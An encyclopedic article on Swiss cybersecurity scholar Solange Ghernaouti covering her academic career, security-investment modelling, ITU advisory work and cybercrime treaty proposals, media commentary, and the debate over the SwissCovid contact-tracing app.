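# Solange Ghernaouti: academic career, advisory work and public commentary on digital risk

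## Education, the Lausanne professorship and the research group

Solange Ghernaouti (born 1958) is a French-Swiss computer scientist who works on cybersecurity and cybercrime. From 1987 to 2024 she taught at HEC Lausanne, the Faculty of Business and Economics of the University of Lausanne (UNIL), and she founded and directs the Swiss Cybersecurity Advisory and Research Group (SCARG). She has advised United Nations and government bodies, and French-language newspapers and broadcasters often ask her to comment on digital risk and, lately, artificial intelligence.

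She spent those 37 years in a business faculty rather than an engineering school, and most of her writing accordingly treats security as something an organisation has to manage and pay for as well as build.

### From designing networks to securing them

Ghernaouti received her doctorate in computing and telecommunications in 1986 from the University of Paris VI, now part of Sorbonne University, under Guy Pujolle, a specialist in computer networks. By then she had also set up a small software development company, according to *A pioneer of cyberspace*, journalist Martine Brocard's 2017 profile of her in the Swiss research magazine *Horizons*. The University of Lausanne (UNIL) appointed her professor the following year, when she was 28. She was the first woman professor at HEC Lausanne, according to UNIL's notice of her retirement, *Solange Ghernaouti honored* (2024). Brocard describes her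 less precisely as the first female professor "in an applied business school".

Ghernaouti began by designing telecommunications networks, and her move to security took most of the 1990s. Her early books are about how to build networks: one on networks and standardised distributed applications in 1990, one on client-server computing in 1993, and one on local networks and telephony, with Arnaud Dufour, in 1995. An early sign of the change is a conference paper on firms that link their information systems to those of other firms. Comyn-Wattiau and Ghernaouti (1994), in *Systèmes d'information en réseaux*, started from the difficulty that such firms want cooperation, integration and security all at once. A supplier who can see a customer's stock levels can deliver faster, but the same connection gives an intruder another way in. The paper sets out to model the components of a security policy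 and then to give guidelines for applying one across several organisations. In the preface to a later textbook, *Cybersécurité*, Ghernaouti (2022) names two books, from 1998 and 2000, as her first wholly on security.

Brocard implies that Ghernaouti's first book was the volume on the Internet that she and Dufour wrote for *Que sais-je?*, a French series of pocket introductions. This is almost certainly a slip, because the networks book came out in 1990, when few people outside universities had any use for a pocket guide to the Internet. Perhaps Brocard meant that it was the first volume on the Internet in that series.

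Biographies of Ghernaouti give different totals for the books she has written. The back cover of the third edition of her textbook *Sécurité informatique et réseaux* gives about twenty, her publisher EPFL Press more than twenty, and Brocard thirty. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a non-governmental organisation on whose board she has sat, gives more than thirty books and more than 300 publications. Much of the difference probably reflects the biographies' age, since the lower figures appear with the older form of her name, Solange Ghernaouti-Hélie, under which she published for years. But nobody explains whether revised editions count as new books, and one of her textbooks has had eight editions. The evidence supports only a total of about thirty, perhaps counting editions. The figure of more than 300 publications comes with no list or definition and remains an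 unverified claim.

Alongside her teaching, she chaired the university's equality commission from 2005 to 2011 and its social commission from 2006 to 2016. Brocard says she was still chairing both in 2017, after more than ten years, which conflicts with those dates. She left UNIL in 2024 and became an honorary professor, a title for retired staff. Several online biographies, including those of EPFL Press and the Global Initiative, are out of date and still present her as a serving professor.

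### The teaching programme and SCARG

In 2001 Ghernaouti co-founded a postgraduate diploma in law, crime and the security of new technologies, the first programme at UNIL to cut across faculties. In 2006 it became a master's degree, which she directed at its launch. Combining these subjects is useful because someone investigating a computer fraud has to be able to read the records on a server and know whether a court will accept them as evidence. Ordinary degrees in computing or law train people for only one of these tasks.

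The programme was still awarding its master's degree in 2022. Valentin Mulder, a project manager at the Cyber-Defence Campus of the Swiss defence ministry's technology agency, received it that year, according to a biography on the website of the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln. Igli Tashi, one of Ghernaouti's doctoral students, holds an advanced master's in the same field, according to EPFL Press. He went on to work as an auditor for PricewaterhouseCoopers and later headed computer security at the Vaud Cantonal Bank. Two careers are not enough to judge the programme's size or quality, but they show the sort of job it led to.

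Ghernaouti's textbook and the Global Initiative both name her as director of SCARG, but neither gives a founding date or a list of members. The group existed by 2015, and Brocard describes it simply as her research team. The people around her whose work is easiest to identify are two doctoral students, Tashi and Lambert Sonna Momo. Sonna Momo's 2009 thesis was on designing dashboards for monitoring an organisation's information security. Ghernaouti and her team also joined several European research projects. SECOQC (2004 to 2008) worked on a network secured by quantum cryptography, which uses the physics of light particles to reveal eavesdropping on an encryption key. E-CRIME, which she joined in 2014, dealt with cybercrime, and PRISMACLOUD, which she joined in 2015, dealt with cloud security. These were consortia of many institutions, so her membership alone does not show how much of the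 work was done at Lausanne.

In 2015 hackers broke into SCARG's website. Brocard writes that the Islamic State was "apparently" responsible but offers no evidence. Ghernaouti told Brocard that the break-in was "a lesson in cyber security from the victim's perspective".

Since leaving the university, Ghernaouti has kept roles at a foundation and a consultancy. The announcement of her February 2026 talk to a French association of information-security reservists, *Penser la cybersécurité à l'heure des IA agentiques*, lists her as honorary professor and as president of the SGH Foundation, a post she has held since 2018. The foundation is also called the Institut de recherche Cybermonde, or "cyberworld research institute". SGH stands for Social Good for Humanity and is also her initials as Solange Ghernaouti-Hélie. The title slide of an October 2023 lecture, *Cybersécurité & Intelligence artificielle*,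 also lists her as founding partner of Heptagone Digital Risk Management & Security, a consultancy in Geneva.

### What "interdisciplinary" means in her books

Nearly every biography of Ghernaouti calls her approach interdisciplinary, holistic or transdisciplinary. The textbook she has been revising for two decades best shows what these terms mean in practice. It first appeared in 2006 as *Sécurité informatique et réseaux* ("computer security and networks"). By the fifth edition (2016), it was called *Cybersécurité* and the original title had become the subtitle. The eighth edition (2025) has 416 pages and 230 exercises.

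The book starts with the three standard security properties. Availability means that a service works when its users need it. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data without the owner's knowledge, and confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Ghernaouti adds properties about people and their actions, such as traceability, the ability to reconstruct what happened on a system and who did it.

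Traceability is an example of the method, because designing a logging system requires attention to budgets and law as well as engineering. Engineers use logs, files in which a system records events, to find out later, for example, the address from which a machine sent certain data. Recording and analysing everything is expensive, so a manager has to decide beforehand which events are worth keeping. The law also requires some records to be kept. Ghernaouti notes that Internet access providers must keep connection data for a period that is generally between six months and two years. Logs are useful for holding someone responsible only if the system identified that person properly.

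Ghernaouti considers risks together because threats can combine. Junk email is a nuisance and a dormant malicious program is manageable, but an email that tricks an employee into activating the program could stop a factory. The common practice of grading each threat separately as low, medium or high, and dealing with the high ones first, misses such combinations. She also insists that security measures must themselves be protected, since encrypting data in transit achieves little if anyone can read them on a poorly protected computer at the other end.

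Still, the book is mainly an engineering book. Five of the ten chapters in the 2022 edition cover encryption, network infrastructure, wireless networks, firewalls and applications, and a sixth covers running a network. Crime, governance and policy have a chapter each, and the section on legal needs is only a few pages long. She adds mostly management to the engineering, with enough law for a security officer to recognize when to consult a lawyer.

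Two other books extend the approach. *Information security evaluation: a holistic approach* (2011), which she wrote with Tashi, covers how an organisation can assess its own security. In Ghernaouti's view, a digital environment is only as secure as its weakest part, so an evaluation has to cover staff and procedures as well as equipment, and certifying a single product such as a firewall is not enough. *Cyberpower: Crime, Conflict and Security in Cyberspace* (2013) shifts the focus from firms to states and considers crime together with conflict between states.

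### A worked example: how much should a firm spend?

Ghernaouti put the economic side of the group's approach into mathematical form in a paper with Dimitri Percia David, Marcus Keupp and Alain Mermoud, who took his doctorate at HEC Lausanne in 2019. The paper extends the best-known model of security spending, which Gordon and Loeb, two economists at the University of Maryland, published in 2002 in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*.

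In their model a firm will lose an amount L if attackers succeed. With its existing protection, the probability of a breach is v. If it spends a further amount z, the probability drops to S(z,v). The spending therefore removes an expected loss of [v − S(z,v)]L, and the firm should choose the z that makes

[v − S(z,v)]L − z

as large as possible. In practice it goes on spending until one more franc removes only one franc of expected loss.

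Calculating the best amount to spend requires an assumption about how quickly spending reduces the risk. One of the two standard forms that Gordon and Loeb use is S(z,v) = v^(αz+1), where α measures how effective each franc is. Take v = 0.5, L = 1,000,000 francs and, for illustration, α = 0.00001. The first 100,000 francs then cut the probability of a breach from 0.5 to 0.25, and the next 100,000 cut it to 0.125, with returns continuing to shrink. The optimal spending is about 179,000 francs, which lowers the breach probability to roughly 0.14 and the expected loss by about 356,000 francs, for a net gain of about 176,000.

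The model's famous result is an upper limit on spending. With this form of S, the best spending as a share of the expected loss vL is ln(x)/x, where x = −αvL·ln(v). (If x is below 1, the firm should spend nothing.) This share is highest when x = e, where it equals 1/e, or about 0.37. So the firm should never spend more than vL/e, here about 184,000 francs, however effective the available protection. The same limit applies to the other standard form of S. Later writers often quote the rule as 37% of the expected loss, as in *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024).

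Under this form of S, the firm should spend extra money when v is in the middle of its range, not when it is very high or very low. If L and α stay the same and v rises to 0.98, x is about 0.2 and the firm should spend nothing extra, even though a breach is nearly certain, because each franc reduces the risk too little. At v = 0.01 it should also spend nothing extra, because there is little left to protect against.

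All of this rests on strong assumptions. The model covers a single moment, so it cannot be used to decide when a firm should invest. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) describes later dynamic versions that are meant to fill this gap. The model also assumes that S is smooth, as if a firm could buy protection in very small increments. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a planning tool built on the model, mentions a published counterexample to the ceiling and notes that the parameters are hard to estimate for a real firm.

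*Cyber Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2017), by Ghernaouti and her co-authors, relaxes the first two assumptions. It lets the firm decide over several periods and drops the requirement that S be continuous, on the grounds that security technology sometimes changes abruptly. Gordon and Loeb had already conceded that real investments are often made in discrete amounts.

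To see why the jump matters, suppose our firm can buy a detection system for 60,000 francs that cuts the breach probability from 0.5 to 0.1, and that half a system is worth nothing. Calculus can't find the best amount to spend, because the benefit is zero below 60,000 francs and then jumps. The firm has to compare buying the system with spending nothing. Buying it reduces the expected loss by 400,000 francs, for a net gain of 340,000, and the firm spends a third of what the smooth model recommended.

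The disruptive technology Percia David and colleagues consider is big data analytics, software that finds patterns in data too large and fast-moving for ordinary tools. They give two reasons why it should make defence cheaper. Once a firm has paid for the system, analysing one more unit of information costs almost nothing. Attackers also have the advantage of knowing where they will strike, while defenders must protect every possible target. If analytics reveal an attack as it happens, defenders can respond there and stop paying to protect targets that nobody attacks. They conclude that security investment should fall substantially. They apply this to critical infrastructure, where potential losses are so large that any saving on security matters.

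The argument is weakest where it moves from "spending can jump" to "spending will fall". If the hypothetical detection system cost 250,000 francs and were the only protection available, the firm should still buy it, for a net gain of 150,000 francs. It would then be spending half its expected loss, well above the old ceiling. The mathematics therefore doesn't guarantee lower spending once S can jump, and the predicted fall depends on assuming that analytics are cheap and effective.

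The 2017 paper, a short conference piece, also contains no empirical test of the argument. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021), a longer paper with almost the same title, writes out the sum over periods and an explicit term for the jump. Percia David, Mermoud and Gillard wrote it without Ghernaouti, and they acknowledge that the model is still untested. Ghernaouti was the third of four authors on the 2017 paper, and Percia David was the corresponding author, so crediting her with the modelling would be rash.

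The larger omission is that the attacker has no budget and makes no choices in either the original model or the extension. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that the Gordon-Loeb level of spending is too low for broad ranges of vulnerability, and that a defender may sometimes do best by spending up to the whole potential loss L. Attackers can also buy analytics, and a version of the 2017 model that included this might well predict higher spending.

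## International advisory work, treaty proposals and honours

In the second half of the 2000s, Ghernaouti worked with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, on advice for governments. The ITU published her *Cybersecurity Guide for Developing Countries* in 2006 and a third edition in 2009. Between those editions, she helped lead an ITU expert group chaired by the Norwegian judge Stein Schjolberg, with whom she later co-wrote a proposal for a world treaty against cybercrime.

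### Advice to governments through the ITU

In May 2007 ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, launched the Global Cybersecurity Agenda, a non-binding framework for governments, companies and other organisations to cooperate on security. He appointed more than a hundred experts to propose what it should contain. They met between October 2007 and June 2008, in a personal capacity and at their own expense.

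The experts divided the work into law, technical measures, organisational structures, capacity building and international cooperation. Ghernaouti led the work on capacity building with Ivar Tallo of the UN's training institute, and on organisational structures with Taïeb Debbagh, a senior Moroccan telecommunications official.

Capacity building here means giving a country the skills, institutions and public awareness it needs to protect itself. In their chapter of ITU's *Global Strategic Report* (2008), Ghernaouti and Tallo treated it partly as a way to deter criminals. A government can make attacks harder, arrest more likely and crime less profitable, and it can reduce the number of vulnerable machines. Training helps with all of these. For example, police who can trace an attack make arrest more likely, and users who recognise a fraudulent email make crime less profitable. They also warned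 of a "security divide", in which a poor country that builds networks without securing them adds a new disadvantage to the one it was trying to remove.

The group's eleven recommendations on capacity building appear in the chairman's report, which Schjolberg and Ghernaouti-Hélie (2011) reprinted in *A Global Treaty on Cybersecurity and Cybercrime*. ITU was to encourage companies to make their products more secure, help users to behave safely, and spread the message through banks, libraries, computer shops and parent-teacher organisations. The experts reached general consensus on these undemanding recommendations. All eleven were for action by ITU, usually to promote or support something, and none had a target, budget or deadline. One member asked for more detail on which skills and efforts were meant. The recommendations on law, which were for states to change their statutes, drew far more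 objections.

Ghernaouti's chapter with Debbagh is more concrete. It proposes a national council to set policy, a separate authority to carry it out, and an emergency response team to deal with incidents. The authority would need some independence so that policymakers could not interfere in how the policy was carried out. The chapter also lists 34 objectives, adapted from an international standard for company security, that a country could use to check its arrangements. One member doubted that every state could create such a council. The report advised ITU but did not commit it to anything, since ITU printed it with a notice that the views were the authors' own.

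In her part of the 2011 book, Ghernaouti argued that each country should write a national strategy, pass enforceable cybercrime laws that also protected privacy, and train both police and users. Neighbouring countries would share alert centres. She thought rich countries should pass on knowledge and skills to poorer ones, and manufacturers should make products that an untrained person could configure. The proposals are sensible, but she did not rank them, so a small ministry would still have to decide what to do first. In 2017 she wrote another manual, *Guide pratique de la cybersécurité et de la cyberdéfense*, for the Organisation internationale de la Francophonie, the association of French-speaking states.

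### The proposal for a world treaty

In 2008 Ghernaouti and Tallo wrote that security on a borderless Internet could improve only through voluntary collective action. In 2009 Ghernaouti and Schjolberg proposed binding law in *A Global Protocol on Cybersecurity and Cybercrime*. They changed "Protocol" to "Treaty" in the title of the second edition in 2011.

The argument for any such treaty starts from dual criminality, the rule that a state will generally help a foreign investigation only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. A fraudster can therefore work safely from a country with no computer crime laws. The Council of Europe tried to solve this with its Convention on Cybercrime, which it opened for signature in Budapest in 2001. Members of the Budapest Convention adopt a common list of offences and investigative powers, and countries outside Europe can join.

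Schjolberg and Ghernaouti thought the Budapest Convention was too old and too European. Its drafters had based it on the crimes of the late 1990s, before phishing and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) became common. By January 2011 only thirty states had ratified it, and Russia had not signed. In the ITU group's discussions, experts from most other regions had treated it as a European convention that their countries might consult but would not necessarily join.

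The complaint about the Budapest Convention's age is the weaker of the two. Schjolberg and Ghernaouti-Hélie note that stealing personal data through a botnet normally counts as illegal access to a computer, which the convention already covers. It also covers spam when the volume seriously hinders a system. The complaint about membership was fair in 2011, but the number of parties has more than doubled since.

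Their draft treaty has twelve articles on offences. Eight closely follow Budapest: illegal access, illegal interception, interference with data, interference with systems, misuse of hacking tools, forgery, fraud and child sexual abuse images. They left out Budapest's copyright offence because many countries, especially in Asia, had no tradition of such laws. They added four offences:

- identity theft, in wording that combines American and Norwegian law;
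- massive and coordinated attacks on critical infrastructure, such as banking or public health systems;
- publicly provoking terrorism, or recruiting or training terrorists, which they took from a 2005 Council of Europe convention and extended to the worst cyberattacks;
- preparing a tool or condition "especially suitable" for committing a cybercrime.

The police powers also come from the Budapest Convention, as does an article on safeguards that requires proportionality and supervision by a judge or another independent body.

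The boldest part of Schjolberg and Ghernaouti's plan was an international court for cyberattacks. They wanted a branch of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in Singapore, where Interpol was about to build a centre with some 300 staff, or, failing that, a separate tribunal. The ICC tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and only when national courts are unwilling or unable to act. Its members would have had to amend its statute to add cyberattacks. The United States, Russia and China are not members, so prosecutors would have had great trouble getting custody of suspects there.

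Ghernaouti signed only the part of the book on cybersecurity policy, so the draft articles and the court are probably mostly Schjolberg's work. But she argued for a treaty in her own name in *We need a Cyberspace Treaty* (Ghernaouti-Hélie, 2010), which described cyberspace as a fifth common space after land, sea, air and outer space, and proposed that the UN's International Law Commission draft rules for it. She wanted the most serious offences to count as international crimes even where national law allowed them. The comparison with the sea and outer space is shaky because every server, unlike the high seas, has an owner, and nearly all servers are in a country that can regulate them. She also conceded that reliable statistics on cybercrime are hard to establish, which makes it difficult to judge how large a remedy is needed.

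### The case against a new treaty

States that preferred the Budapest Convention saw little need for a new treaty, since any country could already join the convention or copy its provisions. Some members of the ITU group wanted to encourage every country to ratify it. A new negotiation would take years and give governments that disliked the convention, clearly including Russia, a chance to write terms they preferred. De Natris reported in *A global treaty on online threats (or the challenges of (inter)national cooperation)* (2012) that a Russian diplomat told a Council of Europe conference in June 2012 that his country did not find the convention acceptable. When Russia asked the UN General Assembly to open negotiations in 2019, the United States and EU countries voted against.

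Human rights groups object on other grounds. Anjum and Abdalla argue in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (2026) that a cybercrime treaty can affect privacy, free expression and fair trials because it shapes criminal law, investigative powers and access to evidence across borders. They discuss the convention that the UN eventually adopted, but the worry applies at least as strongly to the 2011 draft. Schjolberg and Ghernaouti acknowledged that the world had never agreed on a definition of terrorism, and their first article leaves definitions to each state. Their article on provocation covers messages that create a danger of terrorism "whether or not directly advocating" it. A government could therefore label a protest movement terrorist and prosecute someone for a post that never called for violence. Prosecutors would have to prove an intent to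 incite, and the safeguards would apply, but that government's own courts would judge both.

### How the UN convention compares

The General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024. Seventy-one states and the European Union signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, according to the United Nations. By 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatories, as Propp reported in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026), but the United States was not among them. Switzerland had not signed by late September, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

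A state binds itself to the convention by ratifying it. The convention needs forty ratifications to take effect and has three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Soon after the Hanoi ceremony, the Global Initiative predicted that reaching forty "should not take long", which now looks optimistic.

Much of the convention resembles the 2011 draft, but only because both derive from the Budapest Convention. For example, Azerbaijan has used an option in the convention to punish illegal access only when the intruder breaks through security measures with dishonest intent. The 2011 draft has nearly the same option, as did the Budapest Convention ten years earlier.

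The convention differs more from Schjolberg and Ghernaouti's proposals where those proposals were original. It creates no criminal court. It lets a state take a dispute about the treaty to the International Court of Justice, but all three ratifying states have opted out of that provision, according to the reservations in the Dutch Treaty Database. It sets up a round-the-clock network of contacts between states, which Schjolberg and Ghernaouti had thought unnecessary because Interpol and the G8 already ran such networks. It is also the first international treaty to make sharing intimate images without consent an offence, according to Gulf Today's *65 countries sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025). Qatar has also opted out of that article and those on child sexual abuse material and grooming.

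The most revealing difference is over terrorism, which the 2011 draft covers in an article on recruiting and training terrorists. Russia had asked for offences of extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities but got a treaty on hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. It is now trying again through a supplementary protocol, which states will discuss in January 2027. Anjum and Abdalla report that Russia's draft includes terrorism, extremism and public disorder, while China wants to criminalise spreading false information with AI. The EU and the United Kingdom want evidence of a gap in existing law before any offences are added. Norway is wary of new offences where technology does not materially change the conduct. The 2011 article would have trouble meeting that standard, since people recruited and trained terrorists long before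 the Internet.

There is no evidence that Ghernaouti influenced the convention. Propp traces its origin to Russia. Schjolberg submitted a text to the UN negotiators, and his *Proposal for a UN Convention on Cybercrime* cited the ITU group's 2008 report. This shows that he tried to shape the treaty, but not that he or Ghernaouti succeeded.

### The Geneva Declaration of Cyberspace

By 2017 Ghernaouti was campaigning for a "Geneva Declaration of Cyberspace". According to Brocard, it would set out the specific rights of Internet users and the limits of acceptable practice. Ghernaouti told Brocard that the task was like deciding what kind of climate and environment to leave to children. The declaration was a change of approach from the treaty draft, which consists mostly of offences and police powers. Declarations usually need no ratification, which makes them easier to agree on but also easier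 to ignore. Schjolberg also called for a global "Convention or Declaration for Cyberspace" in a foreword dated March 2016, reprinted in Schjolberg (2019).

No government or UN body appears to have adopted the kind of declaration the campaign sought, and UNIL did not mention the campaign in its 2024 account of her career.

### Advisory affiliations

Ghernaouti has also held several part-time roles in Switzerland and France. Her biographies often list them without dates or explanation.

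| Body | Dates | What the role involves |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Centre for Security Policy | By 2015 | Associate fellow: an outside specialist attached to a foundation that trains diplomats, officers and officials |
| Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime | From 2017 | Board member of a non-governmental organisation that studies organised crime |
| Swiss Commission for UNESCO | Biographies give none | Member of a body that advises the Swiss government on the UN's agency for education, science and culture |
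| French gendarmerie | 2012–2017 | Reserve lieutenant-colonel in a military police force |
| IHEDN, the French national defence institute | November–December 2013 | Participant in a regional session covering Lyon, Geneva and Mâcon |

The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime calls Ghernaouti a "former auditor" of the IHEDN. Here "auditor" is a translation of *auditeur*, the French title for someone who attends the institute's courses, and does not refer to financial auditing.

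### Honours

France made Ghernaouti a knight of the Legion of Honour, the lowest of the order's five classes, by a decree of 31 December 2013. Brocard dates the appointment to 2014, probably because the news came out in January.

She has been a member of the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences since 2013. UNIL calls it the Swiss Academy of Technical Sciences, a different translation of the same name. GCSP's *Prof. Solange Ghernaouti* uses "Swiss Academy of Sciences", which is the name of another body.

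In January 2018 the International Cybersecurity Forum, an annual event in Lille, gave its Cyber Book Prize to *La cybercriminalité: les nouvelles armes de pouvoir* ("cybercrime: the new weapons of power"). EPFL Press had published the book's second edition in 2017. The prize is the only one of her main honours that rewards a specific work. The Swiss press has also put her on several lists of influential people, but these reflect visibility and carry less weight than a state decoration or membership of an academy.

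UNIL also calls her a "gold medalist for progress" but doesn't say who awarded the medal, when or for what, so its significance is hard to judge.

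## How she became a regular voice in French-language media

Ghernaouti reached general readers well before she appeared on screen. She and Arnaud Dufour wrote a pocket guide to the Internet for the *Que sais-je?* series. It reached its eleventh edition in 2012 and introduced her to people who would not read a textbook on network design.

Magazine editors already knew who she was, and they included her in their rankings at about the same time. In 2011 the news magazine *L'Hebdo* listed her among the hundred people who count in French-speaking Switzerland, and the business magazine *Bilan* put her among the 300 most influential people in the country. In 2012 *Bilan* named her one of "the 20 women who make Switzerland", and *Women in Business* put her among the hundred most powerful women.

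### From news item to regular guest

In January 2014 the Swiss public broadcaster RTS reported her Legion of Honour under a headline that called her simply "a Swiss expert in cybersecurity". Soon it was asking her to explain other people's news. Avis d’expert‧e‧s' *After Neuchâtel, other doctors in French-speaking Switzerland could be affected* (2022) is the entry for one such appearance, on the evening news of 31 March 2022, after hackers had stolen medical records. The entry belongs to an online archive that Swiss universities run with RTS and its Italian-language counterpart. The archive lists at least thirteen of her appearances between June 2015 and October 2023, including these:

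| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | Whether the dark net is a lawless zone or a last frontier of freedom |
| February 2018 | The growing power of Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft |
| October 2020 | Whether the digital giants' free run is over |
| April 2021 | Technological surveillance, in a debate with her UNIL colleague Sylvain Métille |
| December 2021 | Parliament's response to cyberattacks |
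| January 2023 | Why "the more connected we are, the more vulnerable we are" |
| October 2023 | How hackers have changed |

Foreign broadcasters also featured her. In April 2018 she told the Belgian broadcaster RTBF that individuals were losing their capacity to make decisions. In December 2019 she appeared on Radio France Internationale's Middle East programme to discuss whether tighter border security was an abuse of law. By 2020 the French radio station France Culture had a page for her broadcasts.

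Journalists kept asking her about crime and hacking, but from 2018 they also asked about surveillance and the market power of large companies, topics on which an engineering doctorate is much less useful. That year she also began a blog on the website of the Geneva newspaper *Le Temps*, where she could choose her own subjects. In September 2018 the paper named her in the research category of its "Digital Shapers", a list of a hundred people shaping digital technology in Switzerland, though it was not a very independent judge because it hosted her blog.

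It is unclear whether she still writes the blog. Her biography for a February 2026 talk mentions her textbook and novels but no blog. That is a weak sign that she has stopped, since short biographies leave things out. Her known publications from 2025 and 2026 are mostly books, namely the new edition of the textbook with Dunod and fiction with the Geneva publisher Slatkine.

### Why journalists call her

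She became a regular voice partly because the universities make it easy. The archive exists to show academics commenting on the news, so a producer who needs someone to discuss a data leak can find a professor who has already done it on air, in French and without jargon. Each appearance, good or bad, makes another more likely.

She is also quotable. In its notice of her retirement, UNIL picked out her striking one-liners, including a remark that "the invisible hand of algorithms" had taken over from the market's. She doesn't seem to mind the exposure. She told Brocard that anyone who speaks out risks being disliked, and that what mattered to her was being respected.

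Her doctorate, her textbook and her decades of teaching are better evidence of her expertise than her media appearances, and they support her more on how organisations protect their systems than on what should happen to Google. An invited guest is also not necessarily neutral. Marcel Salathé of EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, was the guest in Avis d'expert‧e‧s' *SwissCovid* (2020), a December report on the Swiss contact-tracing app. He was lead author on a study of how well the app worked, which he wrote with some of its designers.

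Published criticism of her commentary is hard to find. Brocard writes that her approach "does not win her very many friends" but quotes only a former student and a colleague, both admirers. The app is therefore the best test of her commentary, because she made definite claims about it and other people collected data.

### SwissCovid: how it worked

SwissCovid was most useful for warning people about infected strangers whom an ordinary contact tracer would never find, such as the passenger in the next seat on a train. *The Dark Side of SwissCovid* (2020), a critical account by the EPFL cryptographer Serge Vaudenay, describes the mechanism in detail.

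Each phone picked a random key every day and used it to compute a series of identifiers, switching to a new one every ten to twelve minutes. It broadcast the current identifier over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and stored the identifiers it received from other phones. Anyone with the key could recompute that day's identifiers, but nobody could derive the key from an identifier.

When a user tested positive, the health authorities supplied a twelve-digit code that let the app upload the user's recent keys to a public server. Other phones regularly downloaded the new keys, recomputed the identifiers and checked them against those they had stored. The key also let a phone decrypt the sender's transmission strength. The phone could then compare this with the strength of the signal it had received to estimate how far away the sender had been. The app was supposed to warn people who had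 spent 15 minutes within 1.5 metres of an infected user.

The Swiss app relied on an interface built by Apple and Google, which chose the keys, sent and collected the identifiers, and did the matching. The app itself only carried keys between the interface and the server, and applied the official thresholds to decide whether to show a warning. Switzerland was the first country to build on the interface, according to *SwissCovid System*, an account by the federal IT office (FOITT).

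### "SwissCovid ou GAFAMCovid ?"

Ghernaouti published her blog post on 6 June 2020, during the pilot phase and almost three weeks before the launch. GAFAM is the usual French acronym for Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, and the pun has some basis in fact. Amazon's servers delivered the downloads. This was less alarming than it sounds, because the federal offices signed the files and Amazon could not alter them unnoticed. Microsoft kept the app's source code, as Vaudenay and Vuagnoux (2020) pointed out in *Analysis of SwissCovid*. Of the five companies, only Facebook had no obvious part.

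She returned to the subject in a law journal the following March. *SwissCovid, un dispositif médical ?* (Cellier and Ghernaouti, 2021) cites the blog post for the central objection that Apple and Google control the system's core code and no independent body can examine it, so trusting the app means trusting two American companies.

Vaudenay and Vuagnoux had raised the same point in their technical report. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) replied to them that "open source" refers to an application and never to the operating system underneath it, and that there are open-source programs for Windows. It added that only the manufacturers could get Bluetooth's energy use so low. In swiss.tech's *SwissCovid Keeps Your Secrets*, Carmela Troncoso, one of the designers, argued that without a change to Apple's operating system, people would have had to keep the app active all the time, which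 would have drained the battery and put them off installing it. The two companies also had to make sure that their phones could communicate with each other.

Troncoso explains why Switzerland needed Apple and Google, but not why their code had to stay closed. The NCSC's answer is reasonable for the iPhone but weak for Android. *The Dark Side of SwissCovid* notes that on Android the interface came with Google Play Services, a separate package that users can remove without disabling Bluetooth. An earlier version of SwissCovid had run without the interface.

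The law made the official position even harder to defend. The act of 19 June 2020 required public source code for all components of the system. Five days later the government issued an ordinance that left the interface off the list of components and exempted it from disclosure. In July Apple released sample code and Google released part of its code, but outsiders could run neither, so they still could not check what was on people's phones. Ghernaouti's main objection was right when she made it, and the July releases only partly answered it.

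### Privacy and Bluetooth

The designers were a group of more than 25 researchers, according to *The SwissCovid App*, from EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT). Privacy was a major concern for them, so the phones changed identifiers often and did not share their lists of contacts.

Cellier and Ghernaouti replied that the system could not guarantee anonymity. They pointed out that someone who wanted to know whether a neighbour had the virus could run the app on a spare phone and switch it on only when the neighbour was near. Any warning would then have to come from that neighbour. The objection is valid, and the trick needs no technical skill. But it would work against almost any app that warns people about their contacts, so it is an argument against automatic contact tracing in general, not against Apple and Google in particular.

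The article also wrongly says that the warnings came from cross-referenced geolocation data. The phones exchanged Bluetooth identifiers, and the system did not use their location. The article further suggests that the app could, in principle, track a person's movements continuously. The app did not do this, but a bug gave the worry some basis. Phones changed their Bluetooth address and their identifier at slightly different moments, so a stranger with a receiver could link the old identifier to the new one and keep following the same phone.

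Another objection in the article is that the app kept Bluetooth on permanently, while security specialists advise people to turn it off when they don't need it. The objection is fair, but the extra risk was small for anyone who already left Bluetooth on for headphones or a watch.

### Did it work?

Cellier and Ghernaouti called effectiveness the most problematic question. They wrote that 60% of the population had to use the app for tracing to be effective, but that there had never been two million active apps in a country of more than eight million people. The government had said that no scientific data gave a minimum number of users.

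A calculation in *The Dark Side of SwissCovid* supports the government on this point. For the app to catch an infection, the infected person must use it and report the result, and the person they infect must use it too. If r users report an infection out of c confirmed cases, and u people out of a population p use the app, the chance of catching a given infection is at best

(r/c) × (u/p).

In the week of 6 to 12 July 2020, app users reported 72 of 599 cases, and about one million of eight million people had the app. Multiplying the two shares, 12% and 12.5%, gives 1.5%. If both had been 60%, the result would have been 36%. The formula has no threshold below which the app is useless, but halving both shares cuts the result to a quarter.

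The 60% figure was a poor argument, but the pessimism was justified. After the app had been in use for a year, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux estimated in *SwissCovid in the Perspective of Its Goals* that it might have discovered about 1% of cases. Much less than 2% of its alerts may have been useful, yet it generated 5% of quarantines. They also found that it measured distance and duration imprecisely, as Cellier and Ghernaouti had warned. Vaudenay had opposed the official line from the start, so he was not a neutral source.

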